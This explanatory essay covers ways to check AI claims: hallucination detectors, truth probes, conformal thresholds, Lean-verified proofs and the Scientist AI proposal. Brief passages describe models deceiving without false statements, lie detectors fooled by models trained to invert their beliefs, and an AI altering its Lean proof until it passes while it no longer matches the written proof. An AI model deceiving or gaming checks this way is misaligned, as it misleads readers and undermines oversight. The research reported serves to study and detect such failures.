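Checking a claim is no easier than writing it when both depend on a fact the model lacks. For example, a model that never saw Kalai's birthday can't recognize the right date any better than it can write it. A birth record would settle the question, but a model with access to the record could have copied the date from it in the first place. So a checker helps only if it has information that the model lacked or failed to use.

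Checking can even be harder than writing. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved this for a version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game in which a detector replaces the writer. The detector watches the opponent reveal the strings in the language, which stand for true statements, and can test whether a model would produce a given string. It has to decide whether the model ever produces a false one, and succeeds if its verdict is correct from some point on. This is possible only for collections of languages where the detector could also identify the language itself, which it usually can't.

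In the earlier example with integers, suppose the model can output any integer, and the lowest number among the detector's examples is −7. The model hallucinates if −7 is the lowest number in the language, but not if the language contains every integer, and no finite list of true examples can rule out that the language contains every integer. An algorithm that only has to generate numbers in the language can stick to large ones, while the detector has to check everything the model might produce.

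Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. The detector declares that the model hallucinates as soon as the model would produce a statement labelled false. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for expert feedback. But in their game every possible statement eventually gets a label, so the detector only has to look statements up in a growing list. The theorem doesn't show that a detector can recognize a falsehood nobody has labelled. The negative result also doesn't rule out imperfect checkers, which may still catch most errors.

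### What a checker leaves behind

Suppose a draft contains 1,000 claims and 90% of them are true. A checker removes 90% of the false claims and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. This leaves 10 false claims and 855 true ones, so about 1.2% of what remains is false. In general, if a share f of the draft's claims are false, and the checker misses a share m of the false claims and keeps a share k of the true ones, the false share afterward is

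fm / (fm + (1 − f)k)

If each claim answers one question, this system answers 86.5% of the questions, and slightly more than 1% of its claims are false. It therefore narrowly misses both parts of the graded goal with κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If errors are independent, about 31% of its 100-claim answers will be wholly true, compared with almost none in the draft.

An obvious next step is to add another checker that is just as good. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original checker, it will catch nine of the ten remaining false claims. But suppose that 90 of the draft's 100 false claims are easy for both checkers to catch, and both always miss the other 10. Each checker still catches 90% by itself, but the new one finds nothing that the original missed:

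| Stage | True claims left | False claims left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One checker | 855 | 10 | 1.16% |
| Two checkers with unrelated mistakes | 812 | 1 | 0.12% |
| Two checkers that miss the same false claims | 812 | 10 | 1.22% |

In the last row, the new checker makes the results slightly worse because it removes another 43 true claims and no false ones. Testing each checker separately wouldn't reveal this. The developer has to run both on the same false claims and see which ones both miss.

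A checker also removes more true claims for each false one it catches as drafts improve. This one removes 45 true claims to catch 90 false ones in a draft that is 90% true, but about 50 true claims to catch nine false ones in a draft that is 99% true.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Some checkers use only signals from the model that wrote the claim. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily each time the model is sampled. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes correctly answer KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answer KRAS G12D.

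Their method has the model answer the same question ten times. Another model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of answers in group 1, and so on. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If seven agree, two agree on something else and one differs from both, H is 0.80. Ten different answers give 2.30. The system can withhold an answer when H is above some threshold.

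The AUROC measures how well such a score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.698 for the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true.

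An AUROC of 0.79 is a clear improvement, but the checker in the arithmetic above would score 0.925. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUROC of 0.79 has to reject about 56% of right answers to catch 90% of wrong ones.

Some of the method's mistakes come from how it groups answers. In one case, a model sometimes gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as 1 October 1998 and sometimes only the year, 1998. The method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

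A more serious limitation is that repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024). *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that kept the same meaning every time were wrong. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA has the same weakness.

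### Reading a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. They plausibly contain information about whether a sentence is true, because a model that can tell true sentences from false ones can predict the next words better. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of "The sun orbits the Earth", which a text is likely to go on to call an old misconception.

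*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this effect in a very small model. In its training data, true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones internally, which improved its predictions.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence was true. They used 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and always tested the network on a topic it hadn't trained on. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. When they gave one of these language models a few labelled examples and had it judge sentences directly, it did only slightly better than chance. So the activations seemed to contain information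 that the model's answers didn't express.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of a model's activations can separate true statements from false ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubted that such classifiers detect truth. They tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and another one on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, and both failed to generalize in basic ways, for example from plain statements to their negations. They also objected that a classifier can learn any property that coincides with truth in its training examples. If the true examples are all widely believed and the false ones are not, the classifier may learn to detect whether a sentence is widely believed. It would then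 do well on ordinary facts but accept popular misconceptions.

Recent work supports part of this objection. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove misleading cues such as the length of an answer. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the classifier to judge whether that word was correct. Either word was equally likely to follow each answer, so the answer's length and style could not help the classifier. Classifiers trained this way on one set of questions did better than ordinary ones in five of six tests on new sets.

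Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models contain a signal of correctness that carries over to new questions. That seems right, but the signal was weak, with AUROC ranging from 0.57 to 0.74 on the new sets. The three models had only two or three billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

Detecting lies is a different task, which involves checking whether a model's statement matches what the model represents as true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the detectors based on activations or probabilities did much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney and Africa conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Even a perfect lie detector would pass an honest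 mistake, so it couldn't enforce the strict goal.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, also found that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false, as the car dealer's chatbot did. A search for false statements would miss this kind of deception.

### Errors that resemble knowledge

A model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned to associate the two names, which often appear together. It may also guess a stranger's birthplace at random. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether checkers can catch both kinds of error.

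They asked two models 12,293 factual questions, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where each model produced its answer. If this changed the probabilities more than it did on average for right answers, they counted a wrong answer as an "associated" error, like Chicago. One model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others. The AUROC for several ways of detecting its errors was:

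| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The signals work well on guesses but poorly, or not at all, on associated errors. Methods based on agreement among answers also did poorly on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true.

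The attention result follows partly from the method, because the researchers used attention to sort the errors. They didn't sort by probability or popularity, and those signals did no better than chance. The checkers therefore fail on the same kind of error, as in the last row of the arithmetic table. Combining a probability check with a popularity check would do little to stop a model from saying that Obama was born in Chicago.

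Associated errors are also more common on subjects that people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Teaching a model to decline to answer doesn't solve the problem either. After training on guesses, Llama declined 82% of the new questions where it would have guessed, but after training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of the new questions where it would have made such an error.

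### Comparing claims with outside evidence

If a model says Obama was born in Chicago, a biography that gives his birthplace as Honolulu would expose the error, however strongly the model associates him with Chicago. The main advantage of a checker that uses outside evidence is that its mistakes are less likely to be the same as the model's.

Such a checker takes a claim and a passage and estimates whether the passage supports the claim. The checker can be a large language model or a small specialist model trained only to judge whether one text follows from another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on biographies, with a Wikipedia page as the reference. A specialist model with 184 million parameters matched or beat much larger language models while using a small fraction of the computation. Larger language models weren't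 reliably better checkers than smaller ones.

This is encouraging because a system has to run its checker on every claim. But Chen and colleagues assumed the system had already found a suitable reference. In practice, the search may return a page about someone else with the same name, and the checker may then reject true claims or accept false ones. A page about the right person may also contain errors.

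Outside evidence doesn't make the checker's mistakes fully independent of the model's either. The model may have learned a false date from the same web page that the checker retrieves. If the checker is another language model, it probably trained on much of the same text, and it may fill gaps in the evidence from memory. A developer who wants two checkers would do better to pair one that reads the model's activations with one that consults records than to use two language models that read the same page.

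### Guarantees from labelled examples

Most checkers produce a score, so someone has to decide how high it must be for a claim to pass. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting such thresholds so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to text:

1. Collect a model's answers to n questions and label every claim as correct or not.
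2. Score each claim. Their best method generated five more answers and counted how many contained the claim.
3. For each question, find the lowest threshold that removes every incorrect claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the acceptable share of answers that still contain an error.
5. For each new question, delete all claims that score below the chosen threshold.

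With nine labelled questions and α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the system uses the eighth-lowest threshold. A new question also has some lowest safe threshold. If it comes from the same source as the other nine, its threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. There is therefore an 8-in-10 chance that the chosen threshold is high enough. In general,

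P(every claim left in the answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model and any scoring method, even random scoring. A bad scoring method still meets the target, but only by deleting more true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 inputs from each of three datasets. It raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no incorrect claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the original claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the description of his career. On ordinary search questions, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

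The guarantee holds only on average, over new questions and over possible sets of labelled questions. In these experiments, the share of fully correct answers typically varied by about nine percentage points depending on the labelled questions used to set the threshold. A developer aiming for 80% could easily end up with 71%. More labelled questions would reduce this variation.

Stricter targets also require more labelled questions and tend to delete more claims. A target of 99% requires at least 99 labelled questions, and with exactly 99 the system must use the highest threshold that any of them requires. One false claim with a top score could then force it to delete nearly everything. An empty answer satisfies the guarantee, since it contains no errors. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. With α = 0, the method can guarantee only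 a threshold that deletes every claim.

The argument about ranks fails if new questions differ from the labelled ones. Suppose a developer sets the threshold using questions about presidents, but users then ask about local councillors. The model will probably make more convincing errors about the councillors, so the threshold will be too low more often than the formula allows.

Chen and colleagues found a similar failure when they set thresholds using labelled claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from smaller models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, and the drop was large in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible falsehoods. Adding the same proportion of falsehoods to the labelled data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. In practice, a developer wouldn't know what proportion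 to add.

A threshold may stop being reliable when a model's settings change, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models after changing the sampling temperature or storing their parameters less precisely to save memory. These changes altered the scores enough that tests under the original settings substantially overstated the models' reliability. A company that adjusts its chatbot to cut costs may therefore need to label new answers and reset the threshold.

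### When the answer key is wrong

Conformal thresholds and most classifiers depend on labels, and people make mistakes when they label claims. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in labels that paid online workers had produced for earlier research, so they labelled their own data. They counted subjective statements as correct, which means their guarantee covers some claims no reader could verify.

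Expert answers can be wrong too. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

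A checker using the original answer key would have rejected those correct answers, and training on its results would have taught a model to repeat the experts' mistakes. Even with a correct key, answers can be hard to compare, because physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by asking for numerical results, but two problems didn't fully specify the conventions, so they had to accept more than one answer.

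Checking the answers on which an expert and a model disagree improves an answer key, but it can't reveal mistakes they share. If 3% of the answers in a key are still wrong, as may be true of SimpleQA, a system that is always right will appear to be wrong 3% of the time. That key alone can't show that the system meets a 1% limit on errors.

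## Statements that come with a machine-checked proof

If someone writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step without knowing beforehand whether the theorem is true. This is the setting where AI systems have come closest to the strict goal of saying only true and verifiable things.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which appeared in 2013.

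The idea of a proof that a machine could check goes back about a century to the mathematician David Hilbert. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives Hilbert's definition: a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a single rule. If "A" and "if A, then B" are both on the list already, the next line may be "B". Here is a short list with three premises and two attempted steps:

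| Line | Statement | Reason given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 is divisible by 6 | Premise | Accepted |
| 2 | If 12 is divisible by 6, then 12 is divisible by 3 | Premise | Accepted |
| 3 | If 12 is divisible by 9, then 12 is divisible by 3 | Premise | Accepted |
| 4 | 12 is divisible by 3 | Lines 1 and 2 | Accepted |
| 5 | 12 is divisible by 9 | Lines 3 and 4 | Rejected |

Line 4 fits the rule. Line 5 uses the rule backwards, because line 3 allows a step from 9 to 3 but not from 3 to 9. If the number were 18 throughout, line 5 would be true, but the checker would still reject it because the reason given doesn't support it.

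Lean works in much the same way, but it treats proofs as pieces of a program. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If `h` is such a function and `a` is a proof of A, then `h a` is a proof of B, but applying `h` to a proof of B is an error because `h` takes only proofs of A. A complete proof, called the proof object, is a very large nest of these functions. A small program called the kernel checks that every function in it receives the right kind of input.

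A Lean proof has a formal statement, which a person has to read, and a proof object, which only the kernel has to check. The kernel applies the same test whether the proof was written by a person, written by a language model or generated at random.

Storing proof objects takes a lot of memory. Paulson (2026) points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that they aren't necessary, because a proof assistant can be designed so that only its kernel can create theorems. But a stored proof object lets readers recheck the proof with a program they choose, which is useful if they are supposed to verify it themselves.

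### Why an unreliable writer is good enough

Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs and only 10 are valid. A checker that accepts every valid proof and 2% of the invalid ones would pass about 30, two thirds of them invalid. A kernel that never accepts an invalid proof would pass only the 10 valid ones.

The model can also make many attempts at a proof. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof. A sound kernel rejects invalid proofs, so failed attempts only use computing time. Asking a chatbot repeatedly until it answers usually lets more errors through, as Mohamadi and colleagues found with their logic puzzles.

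A system could state a theorem only when the kernel has accepted a proof, attach the proof, and otherwise reply "I couldn't prove it". Such a system meets the first two conditions of the strict goal, as long as the kernel is sound and the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. Whether it meets the third depends on how many of the questions in Q it can settle.

The reliability of these statements comes from the checker, not the model. In one paper, Kelly and colleagues mention recent Lean-verified results and also show that leading models still make mistakes on tasks as easy as counting coffee mugs.

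### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. In symbols, it is

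if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and came with no readable paper. One day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked it, using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier on the Xena blog.

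They first checked whether the formal statement was right. It was already part of Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

Dozens of people then compiled the code and got the same exported proof. To confirm that it proved the right theorem, volunteers put the theorem's statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the proved statement matched it. Several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, also checked the exported proof. The export is plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

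Fermat's Last Theorem, with Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof, is about as close as anyone has come to a statement that is certainly true and that a reader can verify. But few readers have a computer that can check a proof this large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Most people will rely on reports from those who ran the check, although they can choose among dozens of reports from people who don't work for Anthropic.

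A machine check can also show that a statement is true without explaining why, as Torres (2026) notes of the checks in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. That will disappoint mathematicians who hoped to learn something from the proof, but the strict goal doesn't require an explanation.

### What Lean could not settle about Yang–Mills

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's proof shows this for the "pure" version, which has the force carriers but no quarks. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof and accepted it in November.

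The committee spent little effort on whether the proof was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles that, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". On November 3 Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed.

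If it had failed, Lean would still have accepted the original proof. The theorem would have been true, but about some other theory. The committee could have found this out only by comparing the formal definitions with what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills", which no kernel can do.

The theorem also covers only half of the prize problem it comes from. The other half is to prove the "mass gap", which means roughly that the lightest particle the theory allows has a mass above zero. Gluons, which carry the strong force, have no rest mass, yet the energy of their interactions accounts for much of the mass of ordinary matter (Antipov 2026, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*). The mass gap was still unproved in late November, so the million-dollar prize was unclaimed. A chatbot that said "AI has solved the Yang–Mills prize problem" would be wrong, even if it linked to a flawless Lean proof of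 the theorem.

Checking the proof in Lean also did not settle who deserved credit. Douglas and colleagues report that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof can be valid without citations, so claims about who thought of an idea need historical evidence.

Finally, readers couldn't check the result at first because the committee held back the material while reviewing it. On November 25, a month after the announcement, it released everything it still had. Until readers had the Lean files, OpenAI's claim was true but did not meet the second condition of the strict goal.

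### Translating ordinary language into Lean

People usually ask questions in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them. Small differences matter. Buzzard gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

One attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean reads "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Fermat's theorem is about positive integers, whereas Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

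This mistake is fairly harmless because a false statement has no proof, so the system would never state it as a theorem. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose a translation accidentally requires a natural number to be less than 0. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic searches for conditions that nothing can satisfy, and for counterexamples, in the tests that researchers use to compare theorem-proving systems. However, many defects can be found only by understanding what the statement is supposed to mean.

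Translation errors are common. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning in some way. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), the share of an AI agent's translations that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share an automatic judge considered faithful. Human reviewers confirmed 23.8 of those points, so roughly one translation in four was valid Lean that meant something different from the original.

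These figures don't directly give the error rate among proved theorems, because a system is more likely to prove a mistranslation that makes the problem easier. Suppose a system translates 100 hard problems, 80 of them faithfully. Of the other 20, half become false and half become much easier. If the system can prove 10% of the faithful versions and 90% of the easy ones, it will prove 8 theorems that answer the original problems and 9 that don't. More than half of its theorems would then prove the wrong statement, even though the kernel made no mistakes.

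Even people can find it hard to tell which translation is faithful. *The Faithfulness Gap* gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set counts as compact, and a function on it has no maximum, so a word-for-word translation is false. The translation the paper labels faithful adds the condition that the set isn't empty. Mathematicians assume this condition without thinking about it, so a translator has to supply it.

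Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that there is no general method for resolving such ambiguities. They rank problems on a difficulty scale where the halting problem is at level 1, and prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is beyond every finite level. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that translation usually fails on real ones. A system can also ask the user whether 0 counts, or show the formal statement next to the original, so that the translator has less to resolve on its own.

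An AI that has to produce a Lean proof to accompany a written one can change the argument in the Lean version until it passes Lean's check. Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to its written proof. Passing Lean's check therefore gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean files. By Xena's count, this was true of about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might easily assume that it did.

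The best protection is a short statement built on definitions that many people have already checked, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but that isn't always available. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. This makes sense because a mistake in the definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false.

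### Software that meets a specification

A developer can also write a specification, which is a formal statement of what a program should do, and prove that the program meets it on every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries.

The specification can be wrong in the same ways as a theorem's statement. For example, if it only requires a sorting program to output a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, much as a truthful chatbot needs a coverage condition to stop it from saying nothing.

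Lean's own checkers are a good example of verified software. In July 2026 a programming bug in the official kernel let through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Developers fixed the bug quickly, and Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had Claude write a new checker called con-leche, together with a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

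According to De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, we still have to trust that set theory is consistent and that the compiler and other software con-leche runs on work correctly. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could also matter. To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would then have to affect both versions to let the same false proof through. The checks on the Riemann proof included both versions.

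Verification is also spreading to software that people use every day. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved key guarantees of the Signal protocol, which encrypts private messages, and the work took four weeks. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, notes that DeepMind also released the specification, so outsiders can see exactly what the proof guarantees. The proof covers only the protocol, so it doesn't prevent someone from reading a message over the recipient's shoulder.

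A proof may also cover a simplified copy of a program instead of the program itself. In *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, Yamashita (2026) modelled the integer arithmetic of the programming language Clojure in Lean and tested other parts by comparing their results with those of similar code. This turned up 17 apparently unreported bugs. The main data structures passed millions of test operations. The bugs were in separate code around them, so proving the data structures correct would not have removed these bugs.

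### Premises about the world

When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he said he hadn't posted a written version because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. Several programs had checked every step of the proof, but none could check an ordinary claim in the announcement, such as the page count.

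A proof shows that if its premises are true, its conclusion is true too. In mathematics the premises are definitions and a few axioms that nearly all mathematicians accept. Claims about the world need other premises. Take the question about prescriptions in Glasgow:

1. Anyone who lives in Scotland gets free prescriptions.
2. The user lives in Scotland.
3. So the user gets free prescriptions.

Lean would accept this step, and would also accept it if the first line were "Anyone who lives in Scotland pays £10 for each prescription" and the conclusion were that the user pays £10. Someone has to look up the current rule and know where the user lives.

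Medical claims need premises beyond the axioms of mathematics, and those premises are less certain. Suppose 1,000 patients took a drug and 30 had heart attacks, compared with 50 out of 1,000 who took a placebo. A proof assistant can confirm that, given those numbers, the first group had 40% fewer heart attacks, but not that the hospitals recorded the heart attacks correctly. To conclude that the drug would help a particular reader, the system would also need to assume that the difference wasn't due to chance and that the reader is similar enough to the patients in the trial.

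Yesterday's news has the same problem in a simpler form. A system can't deduce "The minister resigned" without a report from someone who was there or saw the letter. The sentence is also hard to state formally. Mathlib defines the zeta function exactly, but there is no agreed formal definition of "resigned" that settles whether it covers a minister who has offered to go but whose offer the prime minister hasn't accepted.

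Proof can still limit how much uncertainty the reasoning adds. If a conclusion follows from premises 1 to n, then

P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + … + P(premise n is false)

This holds even if the premises are related to each other. With ten premises that are each 99% likely to be true, the conclusion is at least 90% likely to be true. With 100 such premises, that minimum falls to zero. A system that reasons over a large store of everyday facts therefore needs very reliable entries, however carefully it checks the logic.

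A proof assistant such as Lean can also list every assumption behind a conclusion, so the reader knows what is left to check. A cautious system could state only the conditional: "If this official page is current and you live in Scotland, your prescriptions are free." Lean can verify that the conclusion follows, and a person in Glasgow can confirm that they live in Scotland, but the proof doesn't show whether the page is current.

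## Training data that separates facts from what people say

Language models learn most of what they know about the world from text that people wrote. When a web page says "The Earth is flat", a reader can be sure only that someone wrote it. Pretraining on that page makes the model assign the sentence a higher probability, whether or not it is true. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won a Turing Award in 2018, wants to change both the data and the training objective so that a model distinguishes "X" from "someone said X". The proposed system, the Scientist AI, is the most developed idea of this kind. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it.

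### What a person would say

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with ordinary training text. People write to persuade, entertain or get things done, so a model learns to imitate how they pursue these aims. They also write many false things. If the internet filled up with pages stating that the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would repeat the claim, and every extra page would make the error harder to correct.

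Users can't easily get round this by asking the model to answer as an expert. Even if a prompt begins with "You are an expert astronomer", the reply is still what a person would say, as Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast.

The diagnosis fits pretraining better than it fits finished chatbots. Ordinary text often shows who is speaking, so a model can learn to continue "According to the Flat Earth Society, the Earth is" differently from "According to NASA, the Earth is". Fine-tuning with rewards for correct answers also favours truth over imitation. Classifiers that read a model's activations can partly separate true sentences from false ones. But users still have no dependable way to ask a model whether a claim is true rather than what a text about it would say next.

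### Rewriting the text

"The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true. LawZero's method would rewrite all the training text along these lines, a step that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call "epistemic contextualization". Each rewritten record has one of two forms:

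- A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proved statement.
- A communication act says that a named source said or wrote something, and gives the date and the place of publication.

The first two examples below come from Bengio and colleagues:

| Original text | Rewritten record | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s² | In its 2025 FAQ, the Flat Earth Society claimed: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" | Communication act |
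| Red is the best color | Yoshua Bengio said, "Red is the best color" | Communication act |
| A program's output for 89 × 97 | 89 × 97 = 8,633 | Factual observation |

Any doubtful statement is treated as a communication act, meaning something a person said, rather than as a fact. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts, so nearly all the training data would consist of them.

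The date and place help because they can change whether a statement is true. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives". This was true in the United Kingdom in 2019 but false there by 2023, and it has never been true in New Zealand.

### Truth as a hidden variable

A model could fit records of what people said just by learning who tends to say what. To prevent this, the Scientist AI uses hidden variables, which are true-or-false statements that aren't observed in the data. Whenever the data records that someone asserted X, the training method must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The model then has to give X a probability, even though the data doesn't label X as true or false.

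The model scores better in training when it finds hidden statements that explain the records well. The single statement that the Earth is round explains satellite measurements, time zones and the contents of geography textbooks, while a flat Earth would require a separate ad hoc assumption to explain each. The best explanation of the flat-Earth pages is that some people share a false belief. More such pages would give the model more evidence about those people but little about the Earth.

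Training aims at a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a claim should have after taking all the evidence into account. In symbols, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

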